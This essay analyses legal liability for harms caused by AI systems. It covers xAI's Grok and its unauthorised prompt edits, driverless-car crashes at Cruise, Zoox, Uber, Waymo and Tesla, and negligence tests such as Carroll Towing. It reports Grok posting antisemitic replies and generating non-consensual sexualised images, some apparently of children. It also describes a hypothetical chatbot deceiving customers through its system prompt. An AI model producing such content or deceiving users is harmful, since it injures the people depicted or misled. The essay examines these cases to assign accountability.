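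### The unauthorised employee

xAI's explanation for May is plausible. The replies were so clumsy that it is hard to imagine a manager approving them, and the company withdrew the instruction quickly. But it had offered a similar explanation in February 2025, after Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee. In May it identified nobody, and the subject was one that Musk had himself been promoting. That doesn't prove he was involved, but outsiders have no way to check the company's account. The researcher Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, pointed to the repetition and called for audit trails.

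xAI may be responsible even if the explanation is true. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) calls this doctrine *respondeat superior*. The scope of employment can include acts that break the employer's rules. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus, even though the company had expressly forbidden this. The employer is not liable if the employee was acting for a purely private purpose. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who leaked his colleagues' payroll data over a grudge.

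An engineer who edits Grok's prompt as part of the job, and breaks the review rules trying to improve the product, resembles the bus driver. One who secretly adds a personal political message looks more like the auditor. xAI hasn't disclosed enough to show which comparison fits.

Vicarious liability makes the company pay for the employee's wrong, but it doesn't turn the employee's intention into the company's own. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) explains that to attribute intention to a company, courts in Britain and Canada traditionally look for a "directing mind", someone senior enough for the law to treat their acts as the company's. Under that test, xAI itself induced the replies if its chief executive ordered the South Africa instruction, but probably didn't if a junior engineer acted alone. Some American courts have gone further by combining what several employees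 knew or did into a single corporate state of mind, known as "collective scienter".

The rules on knowledge are broader. American agency law generally attributes an employee's knowledge to the company if it is relevant to their duties, unless the employee is acting against the company's interests. So a rogue engineer's knowledge of the May change might not count as xAI's, but that of the staff who dealt with the February incident almost certainly would.

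Those staff knew that one person could rewrite the instructions of a bot used by millions. Three months later someone did so again, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that they circumvented the company's review process. Blaming a lone employee weakens the case that xAI induced the behaviour but strengthens the case that it was negligent, because the February incident had alerted the company to the risk.

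The events of July add to the negligence case. In May xAI had promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, yet in July a faulty update reached the public and ran overnight. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, which means it left the bot running for at least three hours afterwards. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed Grok 3's permission to be politically incorrect, but that the newer Grok 4 had a version of it. xAI could answer that it had blamed different instructions for the posts and had since improved its tests. Without proper testing, though, bringing back such a similar instruction so soon would be close to reckless.

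### Sexualised images

The image scandal began with features that xAI offered on purpose. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Within days, a reporter at The Verge used that setting to get topless clips of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. In late December, X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

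xAI deliberately made a tool that would produce sexual images, and another that would alter strangers' photographs. It doesn't follow that it wanted sexual images of children, or of women who hadn't agreed to them. The complaint about those images soon became one about failure to act.

The Taylor Swift clips were an early warning, and by the start of January 2026 the company plainly knew of the problem. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning at that time that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X restricted image requests on the site to paying subscribers, and about five days later it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported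 an investigation that found such material still on the platform.

A company that leaves a feature running in these circumstances may be worse than negligent. If it knows that more such images are practically certain to follow, its fault amounts to knowledge, and its failure to act becomes hard to distinguish from inducement. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, a proposed class action filed in August 2026 accuses xAI of knowingly letting Grok create abusive images and then training the model on them. Training on those images, if proved, would be a clear case of inducement through the choice of data.

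Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

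TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that the US state of Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images since 1 August 2026, and fines the companies behind them $500,000. The ban targets the company offering the tool, whereas X had directed its warning at users. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused in September, although the Justice Department had supported the company.

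Women whose images Grok altered are also suing in California. In July a judge let them keep their names private because their fears of retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI failed in September to get the case paused or moved to Texas. Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable.

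### When the deployer didn't train the model

xAI trained Grok, wrote its instructions and ran the service, so there was no other company to share the blame. Most businesses with a chatbot use a model that somebody else trained. Suppose a car-hire firm licenses such a model and writes in its system prompt that customers must pay for scratches even if they bought full cover. This is false, but a tourist believes the chatbot and pays £800.

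The most detailed guidance on such cases in English law comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. After consulting on a draft, the Taskforce published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind the courts, but in *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

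Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement concentrates on unintended harm. A car-hire firm that knew its instruction was false would instead face a claim for deceit, which the statement covers only briefly. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that deceit doesn't require a person to have reviewed each chatbot message, so long as people were sufficiently involved in setting the chatbot's parameters or objectives. Writing a lie into the system prompt should easily meet that requirement.

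If the firm had merely misread its own policy, the claim would be for negligent misstatement. The Taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's words as the firm's own if the firm presents the chatbot as speaking with the firm's authority. A clear warning that nobody checks the answers would help the firm. Courts are unlikely to treat the developer of the underlying model as having made the statement.

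The law of agency supports the same conclusion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the American definition of an agent as a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. A chatbot is not a person, so existing law treats it as a tool through which the firm acts, much like a printed letter. The car-hire firm is not normally the developer's agent either, because it runs its own business, so supplying the model does not by itself make the developer responsible for the firm's prompt. A consultant who wrote the prompt under the firm's direction could well be the firm's agent, in which case the firm would be responsible for the consultant's work.

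The developer could still be negligent in its own right. The Taskforce thinks this unlikely where a customer uses a general-purpose model in a way the developer couldn't foresee. A company that sells ready-made chatbots to car-hire firms is at greater risk of liability because it knows what they are for. It may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. Contracts usually determine which company ultimately pays, and A&O Shearman warns that such sellers may be unable to recover from the model's developer what they owe their own customers.

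Developers have a further defence when someone else misuses their system. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that developers are unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous, or they had "the power to prevent the misuse" and should have used it. The Taskforce compares general-purpose developers to knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes. The comparison is weak for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can often block a request or close an account, whereas a knife maker loses control at the sale. If the developer receives complaints about the car-hire firm's prompt and keeps serving the firm, its position gets much worse. xAI had even more control over Grok's images, and the restrictions it introduced in January showed that it could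 use that control.

The defence is weaker still when the system acts on its own. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for such harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the South Africa replies, xAI could hardly have claimed that more offensive posts from Grok were unforeseeable. If one of those posts defamed somebody, xAI's liability in English law would depend on whether it had "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya reports that this is more likely when a business deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public, as xAI does through Grok's account on X.

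Users can share the responsibility too. An employee who misuses a chatbot at work can make their employer vicariously liable, although nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself. A customer who ignores an obvious warning may receive less compensation because of contributory negligence. If the tourist already had the correct terms and paid anyway, a court might reduce the award against a careless car-hire firm. It couldn't reduce the award if the firm had lied on purpose, because contributory negligence is no defence to deceit.

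## Driverless cars and sudden braking

The standard example of negligence in AI is a driverless car whose developer never prepared it for sudden braking by the vehicle in front. Regulators' files on real crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and Uber cars show a more specific failure in each case, although all three companies had designed their cars to brake for hazards.

A driverless car's software works in stages. It detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classifies each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, predicts where the object will go, and plans a path that avoids it. An early mistake carries through to the later stages.

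### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the bus had two sections joined by a flexible link and had just pulled out from a stop. The car detected both sections at first, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it.

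The software had relied on a guess about the half of the bus it couldn't detect and given too little weight to the half directly in front. A simpler program that treated the bus as one solid block might well have braked in time. Cruise installed a corrected version on all its cars within two days, then filed a recall covering 300 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice, and no cars had to return to a garage because the software had already been replaced.

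Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph, with no injuries. It calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and says Cruise cars met such buses every day, but it describes the failure as exceptionally rare. The fleet had had no other crash of this kind in over a million driverless miles, and simulations suggested that a repeat was very unlikely even in similar conditions.

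Whether Cruise could have foreseen the crash therefore depends on how one describes the crash. Any motorist expects a bus to slow down, but hardly anyone would expect a problem because the rear section of the bus had hidden its front a few seconds before it braked. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, Giannini and Kwik (2023) ask whether criminal law requires a person to foresee the specific accident or only a general risk of harm. In civil cases, the general risk should be enough, for the reasons Choi gives.

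A claimant would still have to name a precaution that Cruise should have taken. The most obvious is more testing of the software release that introduced the fault on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise could reply that its simulations rarely reproduced the failure. Choi notes that causation becomes harder to prove when a developer argues that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury. A claimant might do better to argue that Cruise should have added a simple backstop that brakes for any surface the car is closing on, whatever the software predicts, or to ask the court to infer carelessness from the crash itself.

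### Zoox and unnecessary braking

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, had the opposite problem. On 24 April 2024 one of its test cars braked hard in Las Vegas for a cyclist who was not in its way. A motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake hit the car from behind. Shepardson and Sophia (2025) report that this fault could arise when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into it.

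The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in May. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that both riders suffered minor injuries and that both crashes happened in daylight, within the conditions Zoox had designed the system for. Zoox could therefore hardly blame the crashes on an unfamiliar environment.

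According to the chronology Zoox submitted, the company introduced temporary measures the day after each crash, updated its test cars in July and finished updating its robotaxis in November. It maintained that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were uncommon and the consequences mild. It still filed a recall for 258 vehicles in March 2025, partly "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA's closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries.

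The software could not reliably determine when not to brake. This complicates the standard example, because a developer that trains its car to brake harder and sooner may prevent some crashes and cause others.

Another Zoox crash shows that companies can take precautions besides retraining. In April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway in Las Vegas and stopped, and an empty Zoox robotaxi hit it after overconfidently predicting that the car would keep going. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that the company suspended all driverless service, found that the error occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed service two days later without its faster Las Vegas routes. It reopened those routes about a week later, after updating the software.

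### Uber's fatal crash

The most serious of these failures, and the oldest, occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

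| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Predicted that she would | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Carried on |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still | Carried on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane | Carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stay still or travel along the next lane | Carried on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane | Carried on |
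| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. The software also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although this was a known case, since Uber trained its test drivers to watch for jaywalkers and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

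Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Whenever avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. At 44 mph, a car travels about 65 feet in that second. If full braking couldn't prevent the crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's own.

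All of this left the test driver as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. People are very bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and Uber had reason to know it. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 test drivers breaking its phone policy. During the same period it cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

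By December 2018, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the delay. It had also found a radar frequency that let the Volvo system stay on, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. These fixes suggest better precautions were available, but they don't prove Uber should have adopted them sooner.

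The NTSB doesn't decide who is liable, and American law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Erica Stanford (2025) observes in *Autonomous AI* that prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company.

### How developers look for rare situations

Finding rare situations by driving more is slow. Suppose one kind of crash happens at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company that has driven a million miles without such a crash can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below three per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have about 150 such crashes annually. Software updates weaken the evidence further, because miles driven on an old version may be poor evidence of how the new one behaves.

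Near misses are more common than crashes, so developers search their driving logs for both. But *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes dangerous events as extremely sparse in ordinary logs. *nuReasoning* (2026) automates the search by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score video clips from 1, for routine driving, to 10, for extremely rare events such as an imminent collision.

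Many developers now test against a catalogue of scenarios instead of just adding up miles. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the PEGASUS project with a systematic version of this approach. The catalogues usually have three levels of detail, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025). A functional scenario is a plain description, such as "the car ahead brakes suddenly". A logical scenario adds ranges for speed, distance and braking force, and a concrete scenario fixes an exact value for each. Six such quantities with ten possible values each give a million concrete scenarios. The Cruise crash depended on one such combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed.

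*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes a catalogue of scenarios drawn from traffic data, past accidents and experts' rules, with impossible combinations removed and the rest ranked by risk. Emergency braking is one of its examples. A developer that had never tested for sudden braking would struggle to argue that such braking was unforeseeable, since it appears in catalogues like this.

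Engineers run most of these scenarios in simulation because, as *SPHINX* (2026) points out, staging them on real roads would be costly and unsafe. Simulation lets them replay an emergency and change one detail at a time, but *ExceptionDrive* (2026) notes that it is less realistic than road data, which gives engineers little control over the hazards. Software that generates dangerous scenes can produce physically implausible ones, and a car that gets better at handling those may be no safer on the road.

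Track tests avoid this problem by using real cars, but they can cover only a few scenarios. After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research in Britain drove a standard Volvo of the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its own car, either prevented a collision or slowed the car significantly.

No combination of these methods covers everything. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards a system could meet where it is meant to operate, and nobody has a complete list of those. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said they had no established way to tell when they had tested enough. As cars improve, the remaining risk concentrates in the rarest situations, according to *Is Your Trajectory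 Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026). Future crashes will probably be more unusual than past ones, and developers will find it easier to say that nobody could have foreseen them.

### The Carroll Towing test

Since the industry has no agreed stopping point, a court can't simply ask whether a company tested as much as everyone else. American judges have another tool, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

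B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

A hypothetical fleet drives 50 million miles a year. Sudden braking by other vehicles causes one crash every 5 million miles, at an average cost of $400,000, so the company can expect ten such crashes a year, costing $4 million in total. Training on sudden braking would cost $2 million a year and prevent 70% of these crashes, saving $2.8 million, so skipping the training is careless.

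Now suppose the fleet drives only 10 million miles a year. It can expect two crashes costing $800,000, and the same training would save only $560,000, so the company can skip it without being careless. Skipping the training becomes careless above about 36 million miles a year.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone on the road near the smaller fleet, because each of its cars is as dangerous per mile as the larger fleet's. Under the test, the company must still look for cheaper precautions. If keeping a longer distance from the car in front cost the small fleet $300,000 a year and prevented half its crashes, it would save $400,000, and failing to do it would be careless. Zoox's decision to stay off its faster routes was a precaution of this sort. A small company that expects to grow should also count the crashes that training would prevent in later years.

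These calculations are only as reliable as the estimates used in them. For the small fleet, training is worthwhile if crashes happen more often than about once every 1.4 million miles. As the earlier calculation shows, a million miles without a crash isn't enough to rule that out. But the claimant has to prove carelessness, so uncertainty about the crash rate tends to protect the company, and a company may therefore benefit from collecting little data.

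Any harm a precaution causes should be counted in its cost. If the large fleet's training made its cars brake too readily and caused two extra rear-end crashes a year, the added $800,000 would cancel the net benefit. Uber's concern about false alarms was therefore legitimate. Its response was much harder to defend, because it delayed braking by its own system and switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic braking while relying on a single test driver.

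The cost-benefit test treats a dollar of the company's costs as equal to a dollar of a stranger's injuries, although the stranger never agreed to that trade-off, and juries may dislike this. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that managers had weighed the cost of safety improvements against human lives. A company that does the calculation and takes the precaution has good evidence of care, but one that ignores the result gives the claimant strong evidence of recklessness.

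### Leaving a situation out of the data

A developer chooses its training data, so it arguably also chooses what to leave out. Erica Stanford points out that company policy, time and budget shape which data is selected. If someone at a company decides to postpone training for sudden braking until next year, the car's failure to handle it results from that decision. On this view, the standard example of negligence is really a case of induced behaviour.

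Leaving a situation out of a dataset is not always a choice. Every dataset omits an unlimited number of situations, and no one ever thinks of most of them. If each omission counted as a choice, a developer would have induced every failure of its system, and the distinction between induced behaviour and negligence would disappear.

A better test is whether the company would have been pleased or annoyed if the car had behaved differently. Uber's software had no provision for jaywalkers, but Uber would have been pleased if it had coped with them anyway. The omission was careless, perhaps reckless, but Uber did not want its effect. However, if the car had braked hard as soon as it detected an emergency, Uber's engineers would have treated that as a malfunction, because they had designed the software to wait one second. So Uber induced the delay, even though it didn't want anyone to die.

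The same gap in training data can support a claim of induced behaviour or one of negligence, depending on how it arose. One company might delete clips of hard braking because passengers complain about jerky rides. Its car would learn to brake gently, as intended, but might one day brake too gently to avoid a crash. Another company might have no such clips because its test cars rarely met sudden braking. The two datasets would look identical, so a claimant would need emails or meeting notes to tell the companies apart. Tools that score driving clips may make this easier, because a company that uses one will have a record of the dangerous moments it found and decided to leave out.

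Even if a company is shown to have induced the behaviour, a court would still have to ask whether the risk was worth taking, which is the question in *Carroll Towing*. Gentle braking is usually good, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be reasonable from a technical perspective. With driverless cars, the two grounds differ in what the company intended, but both depend on whether its conduct was reasonable.

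The distinction is harder to apply to large fleets. In the invented example, a company that skips the training can expect ten crashes a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If knowledge means being practically certain that harm will follow, the company knows that it will hurt people. But a company that pays for the training can still expect three crashes a year, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Treating statistical certainty as knowledge would make almost every large carmaker or railway a knowing wrongdoer, however careful it was. Recklessness better describes a company that skips the training knowing these figures, because recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified as well as on what the company knew.

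## Failures the company already knew of: Waymo and Tesla

Cruise could say that nothing like its bus crash had happened in over a million driverless miles. A company loses that defence once it has notice of a failure. Waymo and Tesla both kept their cars on the road after receiving notice. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had learned that its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Tesla had received official warnings about how drivers used its Autopilot system.

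### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. Waymo had induced the tendency to make way for buses, but it plainly didn't want its cars to drive past children getting off.

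On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who had just got off. According to Waymo, the first event it later traced to the fault happened the same day, when its monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph and continuing past a bus's stop arm. The company knew very little at this point, but it had good reason to search its records for similar events.

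NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that there had probably been earlier incidents. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix and began to analyse how dangerous the fault was. Waymo now knew of both the failure and its cause. It could have kept cars without the fix off the road during school runs until it finished the update on 17 November, but it left them in service.

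Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since August. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates, and in one of them a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days after the letter, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall.

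Those five violations are weaker evidence that the fix failed than they seem. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may not yet have had the update. At the very least, Waymo had reassured the district too early.

The violation on 1 December was more serious for Waymo because every car had the update by then, so the company could no longer assume that it had solved the problem. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo's Safety Board decided the next day to recall the software, which was a formality for cars that already had the new version, and the company filed the recall for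 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It still refused to suspend service. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment".

A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, in the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. Even if the problem was new and unrelated to the fault Waymo had fixed, the company had almost six weeks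 after that request to check that its assistants could recognise a stopped school bus.

The timing of the violations also suggested that Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, and violations in Austin began in the first week of classes in August, but the software that Waymo blamed didn't reach most of its cars until mid-September.

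In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The public figures suggest the opposite, since 19 of the first 24 or so violations in Austin came before the update was complete. NHTSA therefore probably has records of many incidents that the school districts never publicised.

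Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. Even if that is true, violations may have continued, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The first event in Waymo's own chronology didn't lead to a citation.

### Whether Waymo should have suspended service

The district was asking for a lot, since the hours it requested came to more than eight a day and many of Waymo's passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers. Waymo told The Independent that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. On 12 January, five human drivers also passed the bus that the Waymo passed.

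But a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be bad at one thing. Waymo said in December that its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses too, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations then continued. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

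Waymo also had options short of a shutdown. It could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during school bus hours, or put a human driver back in the car for those trips. It has since accepted similar limits for other problems. It restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into floodwater (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo (2026) told the regulator that, after its cars mishandled roadworks on freeways, it limited freeway driving until it could find the causes. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that Waymo stopped using interstates nationwide in November 2026, after California banned its cars from freeways. Waymo would struggle to argue that a restriction near school bus stops was impractical, and it should have introduced one no later than early December 2025.

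A negligence claim requires an injury, and no child is known to have been hurt in these incidents. A Waymo did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but she had run out from behind a parked SUV and no school bus seems to have been involved. The direct penalty in Austin was a $300 ticket for each violation, which is trivial for a company of Waymo's size.

### Benavides v. Tesla

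Tesla's case went to a jury after a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

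Tesla had known of a similar danger for almost three years. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla hit a lorry crossing the highway. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla still hadn't formally done so in February 2020.

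Both precautions were available by 2017, when General Motors began selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla could point out that NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. That helps Tesla argue that Autopilot was not defective, but it helps much less in arguing that Tesla lacked notice of the danger, because a company can have notice without an official finding against it.

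At trial, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, and that the product's name and Elon Musk's boasts encouraged drivers to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The two sides also disputed Tesla's handling of the crash data. The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla said it couldn't find the record until the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla called this an honest mistake. Its main defence was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

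In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it defines gross negligence as conduct reckless enough to show conscious disregard for people's safety. So although the claims concerned a defective product and inadequate warnings, most of the award depended on what Tesla knew.

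The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That cap would reduce the award only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would make it about $128 million. A cap based on the full compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

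The three states also argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. This argument is reasonable for dangers that nobody has discovered yet, but much less persuasive where an official body had recommended the precautions and a competitor was already selling them.

### What makes a failure known

A company has actual knowledge when the people responsible for a system know that it fails. Waymo had this knowledge by 30 October 2025, when a safety committee approved a fix for a fault that Waymo's engineers had already explained.

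A company can also be responsible for what it should have known. NHTSA inferred from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been other incidents, and Waymo was in a far better position to check because it had the cars' records. Austin also mailed a notice of each violation to Waymo as the car's registered owner. A company can't avoid notice by leaving its mail unopened, but the date the mail arrives matters. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district began reviewing its bus footage only after hearing about the Atlanta case, so Waymo may not have heard about the August violations until weeks later.

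American courts treat earlier incidents as notice if they were "substantially similar", and usually apply this test less strictly when the claimant is trying to prove notice rather than the defect itself. The Williston car hit a moving lorry on a highway, and McGee's hit a parked car at the end of a road. The crashes have little in common if the known danger is failing to detect a lorry, but they are very alike if it is an inattentive driver using Autopilot on an unsuitable road, which is roughly how the NTSB had described it.

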